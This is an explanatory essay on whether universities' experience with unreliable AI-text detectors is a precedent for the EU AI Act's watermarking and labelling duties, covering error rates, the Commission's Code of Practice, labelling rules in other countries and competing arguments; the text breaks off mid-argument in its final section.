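# Whether the unreliability of AI-text detectors in universities is a precedent for mandatory labelling of AI-generated content

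## Detectors, watermarks, signed metadata and labels

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether an AI system wrote a piece of text, based on its style and statistics. Universities adopted them once chatbots could write a passable essay, and the detectors wrongly flagged some students who had done their own work. Several studies found that these errors were more common for people writing in a second language. Mandatory labelling is newer. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it, and requires some of those who publish such output to tell the public. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice of 10 June, gives 2 August 2026 as the date these duties start to apply and introduces a voluntary code for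 meeting them. Whether the universities' experience is a precedent for such rules depends on what each method measures and how people use the result.

### Four checks on one essay

Suppose a student hands in a 1,500-word essay as a Word file, and the instructor wants to know whether the student used AI for it. Four kinds of evidence might help: a detector's result, a watermark, signed metadata and a label.

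| Method | Who must act | When the signal arises | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector | The instructor, with software from a detection company | After submission, from the finished words | Does this look like AI? |
| Watermark check | The AI provider, which builds in the mark and supplies the checking tool | While the model generates the text | Does this carry provider X's mark? |
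| Signed metadata | The maker of the software that creates or edits the file | When that software creates, edits or exports the file | What is in this file's record? |
| Label | The publisher, or here the student | On publication or submission | What did the publisher declare? |

Much of the appeal of detectors is that they can be used without anyone's cooperation. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure, in which the program reduces a text to a single score and classes it as AI-generated if the score meets or exceeds a threshold. Some detectors compute the score from statistics such as perplexity, a measure of how surprising the wording is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on samples of human and machine writing. Either way, the evidence is only that a text resembles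 AI writing, and detectors differ widely in which texts they flag. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts, all from before ChatGPT, and found that the share wrongly flagged ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector.

A detector's score is also harder to interpret than it looks. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what "98% AI-generated" might mean. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, a percentile against some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) points out that a single score also does not distinguish an essay that AI wrote outright from one that AI helped to polish.

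A watermark must be added to text before anyone can detect it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermark that the company adopted for its Claude models to comply with the EU rules. A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would work equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would work, and a random number normally determines the choice. With watermarking switched on, a secret key combined with the few preceding words determines it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can test how well the words match the choices the key would have produced. A good match over a long passage makes it likely that Claude was involved. The technique is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

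This check doesn't depend on whether the prose sounds like a machine's. A positive result means that Claude probably wrote or processed part of the student's essay. Because each provider has its own key, another company's model could have written the whole essay and the result would still be negative. The amount of watermark also depends on how many choices the model had in wording the text, so a short passage, or one full of names and fixed facts, contains little of it.

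That dependence affects students who use AI as a language aid. If a student writes an essay in English and asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the student's, so the watermark check may find nothing. But when a student writes the essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a watermark just as an essay written entirely by Claude would.

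Signed metadata is a record stored alongside the text. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls these records Content Credentials and intends them for documents, images, video and audio. Software that follows the standard writes statements about where the file originated, how it was edited and whether an AI system made any of the edits. It then adds a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the content that no longer matches if the content changes, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with a compatible program can later check whether the file and record have changed since signing and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The program does not check whether the statements are true. People can also remove the record, and it may omit edits made in software that does not support the standard.

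For essays, a more basic obstacle is that a student who copies a chatbot's reply into a Word document copies the watermark but not any signed record. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Code for short, separates "containerised" text, which sits inside a format such as PDF or Word, from "free-form" text, a bare string of characters with nowhere to store metadata, such as a chatbot's reply on a web page. The Code therefore accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, and exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model handles), where a watermark is too unreliable.

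A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as an icon with the letters "AI", and is not based on any measurement. The AI Act requires the provider, which supplies the AI system, to mark content, and the deployer, which uses the system, to label it. The labelling duty covers only certain kinds of published material, which do not include ordinary coursework. The nearest equivalent in a university is a student's statement of what help they had, and its value depends on the student's honesty and knowledge. According to the Code, even an accurate label indicates only that content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy.

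In practice, one tool may combine these methods. The Code allows providers to add forensic detection, which needs no mark placed in advance, to catch text whose watermark someone has removed. According to the Code, however, forensic detection is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. A university that submits an essay to a provider's checking service could get back either a watermark result or the kind of estimate an AI-text detector gives. The Code requires the service to indicate which it is, as far as technically feasible, but an instructor who overlooks the indication is no better off than one using an AI-text detector.

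### Error rates

Any check that flags texts, whether by style or by watermark, can flag a text wrongly or miss one it should flag. The false positive rate is the share of texts without AI involvement (or without the watermark) that the check flags. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated (or watermarked) texts that it flags. Researchers can estimate both rates by running the check on texts whose origin they know. An instructor with a flagged essay doesn't know its origin and needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged texts that the check flagged correctly.

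Schnell gives the example of a hypothetical detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, so the predictive value is about 16%. If AI wrote half of the essays, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and the predictive value rises to 95% solely because the share of AI essays is higher.

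When AI essays are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. If Schnell's detector caught every AI essay in the first batch, its predictive value would rise only from 16% to 17%. If its false positive rate fell to 0.1%, it would flag about 10 human essays instead of 495, and its predictive value would be about 91%. So a positive result from a watermark check with a very low false positive rate would be stronger evidence against a student than a typical detector score, even if the check missed a good deal of AI writing.

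### From a signal to a finding about a student

Even a correct flag does not establish misconduct. According to Schnell, an accuser who observes that a passage resembles machine writing must still show that it came from a machine, that this student used the machine, and that doing so broke a rule. No step follows logically from the one before, and each needs its own evidence. Schnell also separates three questions that disciplinary cases tend to conflate: what kind of source produced the text (attribution), what connects the work to a particular person (authentication), and whether that person worked under the permitted conditions (compliance). Answering one does not settle the others. A student may be the author of an essay in every ordinary sense and still have used forbidden help, and another may have used AI exactly as the course allowed.

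A watermark strengthens the early part of this chain because it is better evidence than resemblance that the words came from a particular provider's model. It helps much less with the later part. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that it does not identify the user or carry any information about authorship. In the earlier example of the student who wrote in Spanish and had Claude translate, the check correctly reports a watermark, but the student has committed no offence if the course permits translation software.

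How much an instructor must still prove after a watermark result depends on the course's rules. If the course bans generative AI altogether and the student denies using any, a reliable result contradicts the denial, and it would be strange to ignore it. But if the course allows some uses and forbids others, the same result does little to show whether the student broke the rules, so the instructor needs drafts, notes or a conversation about the essay. Schnell recommends this kind of evidence but grants that it is fallible too, since an oral examination also tests composure and verbal fluency.

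### What an argument from precedent needs

In law, a precedent is a court's decision that later courts must follow when the facts of a new case are the same in all relevant respects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains. Universities' trouble with detectors does not bind legislatures in this way. In the debate over labelling, "precedent" means a policy lesson, in which the way something failed before gives reason to expect the same failure again. A court can decline to follow a precedent by *distinguishing* it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different outcome. People who reject the comparison between detectors and watermarks are making a similar argument.

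Treating detectors as a precedent for labelling is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form: one thing resembles another in known respects, the first has some further feature, and therefore the second probably has it too. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. Detectors and watermark checks both take in a text and return a result about AI, and the same dean may receive both results, but these similarities matter little until someone identifies which shared feature, if any, caused the original harm. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that a causal relation connect the known similarities to the feature being inferred, and that the two cases not differ in anything essential to that relation.

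Cartwright (2013) sets a similar standard for using evidence in policy. A policy's result in one place is evidence about another only if the policy can play the same causal role in both and the new place has the supporting conditions the policy needs. This reasoning applies equally to harmful results, so an argument that labelling will repeat the detectors' failure needs a documented failure, an identified cause, and evidence that the same cause also affects labelling.

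Hesse's conditions may be too demanding when the conclusion is modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as too strict and cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. With no known causal link, he conjectured that metal points would attract lightning as well, and concluded only that someone should try the experiment. By the same standard, a loose likeness between detectors and watermarks is reason enough to test watermark checks before a university relies on them, but not to claim that they will fail.

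Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of a set of essays by non-native speakers. But a student is wrongly accused when software flags the essay and a person treats the flag as proof, so the scope of the precedent depends on which cause matters. If it is the software's tendency to mistake predictable prose for machine prose, the precedent concerns technology. It then extends to watermark checks only so far as they make comparable mistakes, which can be measured. If instructors and committees are too ready to convict on a score, the precedent concerns institutions and extends to any signal they receive, however accurate. In that case, the student with the translated essay could be wrongly accused even without a technical error.

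Answering the institutional question requires evidence about procedures and habits, which laboratory tests of watermarks don't provide. The old habits could already recur, because the European Commission's Code promises educational institutions free access to providers' checking tools, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists educational organisations among those eligible for the private preview of its watermark detector.

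## What the labelling rules require, and which of them cover text

Universities gain access to providers' checking tools through Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the article's purpose is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation and fraud. Article 50 binds providers and deployers, and does not govern what an instructor does with the result of a check.

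Article 50 contains four duties. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and deployers must tell people when software is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to label some of it. The marking duty covers most prose that a chatbot produces, while the labelling duty covers only a narrow class of published writing.

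### The provider's duty to mark

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The Commission's guidelines treat marking and detectability as separate requirements, so a company that watermarks its text but gives nobody a way to check for the watermark breaks the rule. A document that mixes a person's paragraphs with a model's still counts as synthetic content.

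The provider's methods must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. A method is effective if it detects the provider's marks and helps people tell artificial content from other content. It is reliable if it is accurate under normal conditions, and robust if it remains accurate after someone has altered the content, whether innocently or to defeat the check. It is interoperable if checks work across different companies' systems. These requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. This qualification matters for text, where the available methods are weaker, because a provider can comply by using a method known to be imperfect.

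Any organisation is a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, or if it retrains another company's system and offers the result as its own. A university with its own branded writing assistant could therefore be responsible for marking the text it generates, although it may rely on a watermark that the maker of the underlying model has built in.

Under the guidelines, the duty does not cover very short outputs, such as single words and captions, or source code, including comments that are integral to it. A computer science department should therefore not expect programming assignments to contain marks identifying AI-generated code.

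For essays, the exemptions for editing matter more. The marking duty does not apply where the AI only assists with standard editing, or where it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The Commission lists grammar correction, spellchecking and minor stylistic polishing as exempt, and summaries as needing a mark. The law firm Covington described draft guidelines that treated AI translation as a substantive change requiring marking, but the final text lists it as exempt. Providers may still watermark translations, as Anthropic does.

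The guidelines do not draw a clear line between polishing a text and rewriting it. Under their general test, editing is no longer standard once it materially changes a text's meaning, style or intent, but their example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning" together. If a student asks a chatbot to make a paragraph sound more academic without changing the argument, only the style changes, and the two passages point to different answers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

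### The deployer's duty to label

Article 50(4) has two parts. The first requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition does not cover text, even if the text is deceptive.

The second part covers AI-generated or manipulated text that a deployer publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Under the guidelines, text is "published" if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated readers can access it, which excludes private correspondence and an organisation's internal documents. The text must also convey knowledge, opinions or facts. "Public interest" includes politics, public health, the environment and any scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. An AI-generated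 summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision qualifies, but a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user does not. An essay that a student hands to an instructor is not covered either, because it is not published in this sense.

Text that meets all these conditions still needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spellcheck or a cursory approval is not enough, and the exemption lapses if the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The person or body with editorial responsibility must carry ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find that person or body's contact details easily.

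This rule affects universities more when they publish than when they teach. One example in the guidelines is an academic blog that its authors have altered with AI. It needs no label because colleagues have peer-reviewed it and the research centre that runs it takes editorial responsibility. If the same centre posted AI-written articles on public health without review, it would have to label them.

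Article 50(2) has no equivalent exemption for human review. A newspaper article that a chatbot drafted and an editor checked may therefore appear without a label and still contain a watermark.

Article 50(5) requires this information to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to be provided no later than the "first interaction or exposure". Readers must be able to see a label without special tools. The Code suggests placing its "AI" icon above the text, near the headline or in a notice at the beginning. Under the guidelines, "first exposure" to a machine-readable mark occurs when a person decides to verify the content and opens the detection tool, so a watermark informs only people who check for it.

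### Fines and dates

A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. The law firm Faegre Drinker confirms that legislators have formally adopted the amendment. The transition period, now over, covered only marking and detection under Article 50(2), so deployers have had to label deepfakes and public-interest text since August.

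Providers do not have to mark what their systems generated before 2 August, but deployers who publish a public-interest text after that date must label it even if the AI wrote it earlier. Because of the transition, some university essays from the autumn of 2026 may come from systems that did not yet have to mark anything.

The guidelines took longer to become official. The European Commission approved the English text on 20 July in a covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), which stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

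### What the Code asks of providers

A company may comply with Article 50(2) in its own way, but signing the Code is simpler. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. Authorities will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that does not sign should expect more requests for information and should explain how its measures compare with the Code's. Locize, a translation software company, reports that the first list of signatories, from 31 July 2026, named 83 providers, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic.

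For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a Word document, the Code currently requires providers to apply two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark. For free-form text, a watermark alone is enough, and the minimum length is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The drafters chose that minimum because current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the minimum to fall as methods improve. A full essay is far above it, but a short exam answer may not be.

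A provider may also log the text its system produces and compare a submitted text with that log. The Code allows logging of text as a supplement to a mark, subject to privacy safeguards, but not as a substitute for one. A word-for-word match over several pages is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it would not prove that the AI composed the words, because the log would also include a student's own essay if a chatbot had returned it with two commas corrected.

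A provider must also offer a free way to check for every kind of mark it uses, as a public specification, a program or an online service. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large volumes of requests if their tool is expensive to run. But every provider must give free, unlimited access to educational institutions, regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations. A university could therefore afford to screen all its coursework instead of only essays that have raised suspicion. This would subject far more honest students to the check, and even a small false positive rate would then produce a steady number of wrong flags.

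Normally, anyone who may encounter the content should be able to use the tool. The Code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because checks for them "may produce misleading or low-confidence results". Until more reliable methods arrive, providers may restrict access to verified expert users with a legitimate need. The Code lists educational and research organisations among these users, along with regulators and fact-checkers.

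The Code allows providers to withhold these results from the public because they may mislead, yet it counts universities as experts because of the kind of organisation they are. An instructor who has access through a university may know no more about false positive rates than anyone else. Providers must apply "appropriate access controls and safeguards", a phrase that could cover training but does not clearly require it. The Code only encourages them to explain how to interpret a result, though it mentions education as a sensitive context where such help would be useful.

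The protection for submitted text is firmer. A provider whose tool requires users to upload content must treat that content as sensitive, delete it immediately after the check, and keep no verbatim copy.

Forensic detection, the Code's name for what AI-text detectors do, is optional. The drafters judged it not yet "mature enough", so a provider cannot use it in place of a mark, and a provider that adds it may restrict the results to verified experts. Their judgement is the closest thing to an official assessment of detectors, and it supports those in the debate over precedent who want to treat watermarks differently. However, the drafters were deciding only what a provider may rely on to comply with the Act, and universities remain free to use detectors as before.

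The drafters did not fully trust text watermarks either. They accepted them as sufficient for compliance but let providers withhold the results of watermark checks from the public. These positions are compatible because Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible. A university therefore cannot treat a provider's compliance with the Act as proof that the provider's watermark check is reliable enough for a misconduct case.

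Each provider's tool finds only that provider's watermark, so an instructor who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used also doesn't know which tool to use. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to implement a solution. They may adopt a standard way of sending one query to several providers' tools, embed a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which tool to use, build a shared detection service, or find another method that works comparably well.

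If an instructor runs one essay through ten independent watermark checks, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one wrongly flags it is about 1%. A signpost could avoid this by directing the instructor to a single tool. But a service that queries every provider would need a lower error rate for each check.

### Error rates without a number

This scheme depends on how often the checks are wrong, but the Code requires signatories to demonstrate "low error rates" without setting a maximum. A provider could describe a false positive rate of either 1% or 0.01% as low. On 10,000 essays written without AI, the first rate would produce 100 wrong flags and the second would produce one.

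The Code requires a provider to test its check on content that carries its mark and on other content, possibly including the output of other companies' systems. The provider must also measure how accuracy varies with the length, diversity and meaning of what its own system generates. The Code does not require it to compare false positive rates among groups of human writers, so a provider could pass the tests without finding out whether its check wrongly flags second-language writers at a different rate.

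Providers must then repeat the measurements on altered text, including text that has been paraphrased, translated into another language and back, or changed by swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. They must also cover deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy a watermark. Copying is the most worrying of these for a student, because it could make human writing look like a model's.

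Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may test against internal ones and industry best practice. Involving independent experts is optional. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators who enforce the Act, can request a provider's compliance documentation and access to its tools. The Code requires providers to report their accuracy measurements but does not explicitly require them to publish the results. A university could therefore receive a free tool without the false positive rate needed to estimate its predictive value.

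It may know even less about how well its staff understand the results. Under the Code, a detection tool is effective when people can access its results and understand what they mean, but the Code sets no numerical measure of this and makes user studies optional. The European Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and could tighten these provisions when it does.

### Rules outside the EU

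Other jurisdictions have also adopted labelling rules, but several of them leave out text, the medium in which universities had their trouble with detectors.

| Rule | Start date | Does it cover text? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Yes, with exemptions for editing |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Only text published on matters of public interest without human review and editorial responsibility |
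| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | No |

California's law is the closest in design to the EU's marking duty. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in what the systems create and to offer the public a free detection tool. Both requirements cover only images, video and audio, so the law does not require a provider to mark the essays its chatbot writes. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

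India's rules, which the government issued on 10 February 2026, require labels and embedded metadata for "synthetically generated information". They define this as audio, visual or audio-visual material that seems real, which leaves a similar gap for text. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that offer generative AI to indicate that AI produced the output. This duty covers output in any medium, including text, and a stricter one applies to realistic sound, images and video. Both duties fall on businesses that offer AI products and services, so the Act does not require a student who uses a chatbot to label its output. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

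China's measures are the strictest on visible labels for text. A provider must put a notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of the text, or in the interface around it. It must also record the content's origin in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. If a student copies a paragraph out of the file, the metadata is not copied with it. Nothing prevents the student from deleting the notice except the rule against maliciously removing labels.

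Online platforms in China must check what users upload, and the strength of the notice they add depends on what they find. If the metadata records that the content was AI-generated, the platform tells readers so. If there is no such record but the user declares that AI was involved, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI output. This last case resembles what universities did with detectors, because a platform may attach a public notice to a person's writing based on a software estimate alone.

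## Four answers to whether the detectors are a precedent

Few people in the debate over AI-generated text use the word "precedent". The debate picked up in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude would watermark its writing, and most of it concerns how a teacher or examiner should interpret a detection result. People rarely discuss visible labels, because the labelling duty does not cover coursework. There are four answers to whether the detectors are a precedent. Some writers state one outright, but more often they give a premise or two without reaching a conclusion about the law, so a complete argument has to combine what several people have said.

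### Labelling will repeat the failure

People who expect a repeat think that much of the trouble lay in how universities handled the detectors' results, and that the same habits remain. At full strength, the argument runs:

1. Universities treated a detector's score, which is at best a probability, as proof of misconduct.
2. They did so because the staff who act on such results seldom know their limits, and because a student has little means of answering a number.
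3. A watermark result is also a probability, and it will reach the same staff under the same procedures.
4. Writers who use AI for permitted help, such as translation, will submit watermarked text, just as writers who let AI do all the work will.
5. Nothing in Article 50 limits what a university may infer from a watermark.
6. Therefore, universities will again accuse people who broke no rule, and many of them will be people who needed help with their English.

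Critics of detectors provide evidence for the opening premises. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, includes the case of an autistic student whom a university penalised and later cleared, after the same software had twice flagged the student's own writing. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), Goldbach, who built plagiarism software for a decade, explains why a detector's score is hard to contest. A plagiarism match came with a source and a date that everyone at a hearing could inspect, whereas a detector gives a number without showing what it found.

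*Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University article, draws the clearest link from detectors to watermarks. Anthropic states the limits of its watermark on its help pages, but a professor, a hiring manager or a court will act on a result without having read those pages, and Article 50(2) does not require anyone to make sure they know the limits.

Several writers point out that watermarks also mark text written with permitted help from AI. In an example from Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), communications staff ask Claude to clean up or translate a press release that a person drafted, and the release then carries an AI signature. In *A watermark is not proof*, akesha expects multilingual students, disabled students and students whose instructors allow AI tools to be over-represented among marked submissions. The Next Web (2026) adds that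 the mark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate", since a rewrite by a second model probably removes it.

The conclusion has fewer outright supporters. Meyer, who grew up in a Spanish-speaking country and uses Claude to untangle English sentences that follow Spanish word order, states it in the title of *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*. Bassett (2026), who is responsible for academic integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia, comes close in *Does 'AI-watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?*. He argues that institutions would be unwise to rely on either watermarks or detectors, mainly because both give a false sense of security. He also mentions reports that OpenAI held back an earlier text watermark partly out of concern for non-native English speakers. Teaching with Machines, a newsletter for educators, raises the same prospect through a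 series of questions in *The student says, “I wrote it.” AI disagrees*, about whether schools could still accuse students over AI use the schools had permitted, and face the same appeals and lawsuits.

Bassett and the newsletter both warn schools and universities, and neither opposes the marking duty. Their warnings become an argument against the law only if harm to honest writers counts as a failure of the law. That view is reasonable, but marking could serve the law's stated aims, such as reducing fraud, and still cause trouble in universities as a side effect.

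Two of the premises also have weaknesses. The premise about permitted help is too broad if it includes light proofreading, so the risk is mainly to students who submit text that AI translated or substantially reworded. The premise about unchanged procedures assumes that universities have learned nothing. Bassett reports that a growing number of institutions have abandoned detectors over accuracy, bias, procedural fairness and students' successful legal challenges overseas. But a university that dropped its detector only because the software was inaccurate may well trust a more accurate check in the same way.

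### Marking at the source is different

Supporters of marking locate the cause of the false accusations in the software. Their argument is:

1. Detectors wrongly flagged students because they infer origin from style, and some people's style resembles AI's.
2. A watermark check ignores style, and text without the watermark matches the planted pattern only by chance.
3. The cause of the detectors' errors is therefore absent from a watermark check.
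4. The legal duty to mark falls on companies. It asks nothing of writers and creates no offence of using AI.
5. Teachers, editors and others will want to know whether AI produced a text, and without marks they can only guess from style.
6. Therefore, the detectors' failure gives no reason to expect marking to fail in the same way, and is itself a reason to mark text at its source.

*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (Räz, 2024) explains why a planted pattern is better evidence than style. Räz, a philosopher, points out that a text's authorship can be proved if the text has a property that only one author could have given it. In the simplest scheme he describes, the key and the preceding word determine how the model's vocabulary is split into two equal lists, green and red, and the model picks only green words. A writer who doesn't know the lists picks green about half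 the time, so the chance that *T* words of ordinary writing are all green is 1/2^*T*, or about one in a million for 20 words. Working schemes are less strict, because banning half the vocabulary at every step can spoil the prose, but they use the same principle. The chance of an accidental match depends on the length of the text and the design of the scheme, and a plain or formulaic style should not by itself make a match more likely.

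Anthropic says that detection companies do not have its watermark key, so they look for habits of phrasing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". It calls this "fundamentally different from checking for a watermark". Anthropic is describing its own product, but more detached observers agree on this narrow point. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) judges watermarks accurate and harder to erase or forge than other means of identifying AI content, though not foolproof. UNU has worries about professors and courts, but it too considers accidental matches with human writing unlikely.

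The claim that the detectors' failure is a reason for marking dates back to at least 2023. That May, Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) urged AI companies to tie generated text to information about where it came from. In July, OpenAI withdrew its own detector. A note added to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives low accuracy as the reason and announces research into "more effective provenance techniques for text". *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) applied the idea to coursework, proposing a statistical framework for watermark checks and simulating different kinds of classes, including one with small subgroups of students.

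These arguments were for companies to mark text voluntarily, or for teachers to use the marks. The further claim that detectors' failure justifies a legal duty is inferred from them. The companies say they mark text because EU law requires it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company is applying it to ChatGPT in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to make it a worldwide default.

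The premise that the duty falls on companies is broadly right, with one possible exception. Hemmer reports in *UvA investigates impact of AI watermarks on its own chatbot* that the University of Amsterdam runs a chatbot on outside models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and is trying to find out whether this makes the university a provider. If it does, the university would have a duty to ensure that the chatbot's output is marked, and its own instructors might later check for those marks. Students would still have no duty under the Act, but others could use the marks it requires as evidence against them. The premise therefore does less to answer the fear of false accusations than its supporters suppose.

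The premise about guessing also has a gap, because it supports marking only if marks replace some of the guesswork. Each check covers only one provider, so a university that wants to catch every kind of AI use has a reason to keep its old detector alongside the new checks, which would expose its students to the errors of both.

### The precedent concerns use, not technology

A third group of writers accepts marking and objects to what people may do with it. Their argument does not require watermarks to be unreliable:

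1. A watermark shows that a particular provider's model probably processed a text.
2. Whether a student committed misconduct depends on other facts, chiefly who did the intellectual work and what the course allowed.
3. A more accurate check would not supply those facts.
4. Detectors did their harm when institutions treated a result as sufficient grounds for a penalty.
5. Marking has uses that involve no penalty, such as informing readers or studying how much text comes from AI.
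6. Therefore, providers should mark content, and institutions should limit by rule what a mark may prove and who may be punished on the strength of it.

Hijazi (2026), a consultant at the higher education company QS, states nearly all of this in *Mark my words*. Hijazi imagines three students whose essays could all test positive for a watermark. One drafted every claim and asked a model for help with the language, one submitted the output of a short prompt, and one is dyslexic and used the model under an agreed accommodation. Because the test cannot tell these cases apart, Hijazi would let a watermark prompt an inquiry and corroborate other evidence, such as drafts, version histories and an oral explanation of the work, but never establish misconduct on its own.

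He also wants the institution's rules to include this and a way for students to challenge a result, because a tool that starts as one input among several can gradually become decisive. He would make the offence unauthorised use or a dishonest declaration, never the mere presence of a watermark. Cambridge already requires students to acknowledge permitted AI use, and Durham requires a declaration for assessed work. Universities also have hearings and appeals for students they suspect of lying, so they don't need a new disciplinary system.

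akesha reaches much the same position. Marking is a step in the right direction, and a watermark may justify a conversation, but by itself it should not lead to an allegation, a lower grade or a disciplinary finding. In Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, a philosopher welcomes the new transparency and argues that society first needs some agreement about which uses of AI are wrong. Otherwise readers will take a researcher's polished English and a wholly machine-written list of productivity tips as the same offence, since both carry the same watermark.

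The most demanding version of the third premise comes from Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, which previews a paper written with Julian Savulescu, Udo Schüklenk and Sebastian Porsdam Mann. They argue that even with a technically perfect watermark, AI-influenced wording in academic publishing may correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually. They grant that even imperfect evidence of AI involvement can help someone investigating a possible breach of the rules. If they are right, limits on the use of detection will be needed however much it improves.

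The same reasoning applies to detectors. Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* describes students who now revise their essays mainly to lower an AI score, some by adding grammatical mistakes. It urges universities to explain what they use the software for, how they interpret its scores and what the scores cannot show.

Providers have also set limits. OpenAI grants access to its text watermark detector case by case, to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Rijo quotes the company's reason as "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". For images, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public checking tool draws no definite conclusion when it finds no mark. These limits control who can run a check and the wording of the result, but a university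 with access can still draw any conclusion it likes, so they don't replace Hijazi's rules.

The main reason to doubt that such rules would work well is Hijazi's own remark about inputs that gradually take over. A panel that starts with a positive watermark result may read a thin set of drafts as confirmation. It would then comply with a rule against relying on the watermark alone while relying on it in practice. "Corroborating at most" also seems too weak a description of a reliable watermark when a course bans AI altogether and the student denies using any.

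### The record is out of date

The remaining answer challenges something that the other parties to the debate tend to take for granted, namely that detectors don't work:

1. The common belief that detectors fail, and fail second-language writers most of all, comes largely from tests of the tools available in 2023.
2. The best current detectors are far more accurate, including on the work of those writers.
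3. A past failure supports a prediction only as long as its cause persists.
4. Critics of watermark checks cite the detectors' failure as a warning, and supporters of marking cite it as the reason marks are necessary. Both assume that the failure continues.
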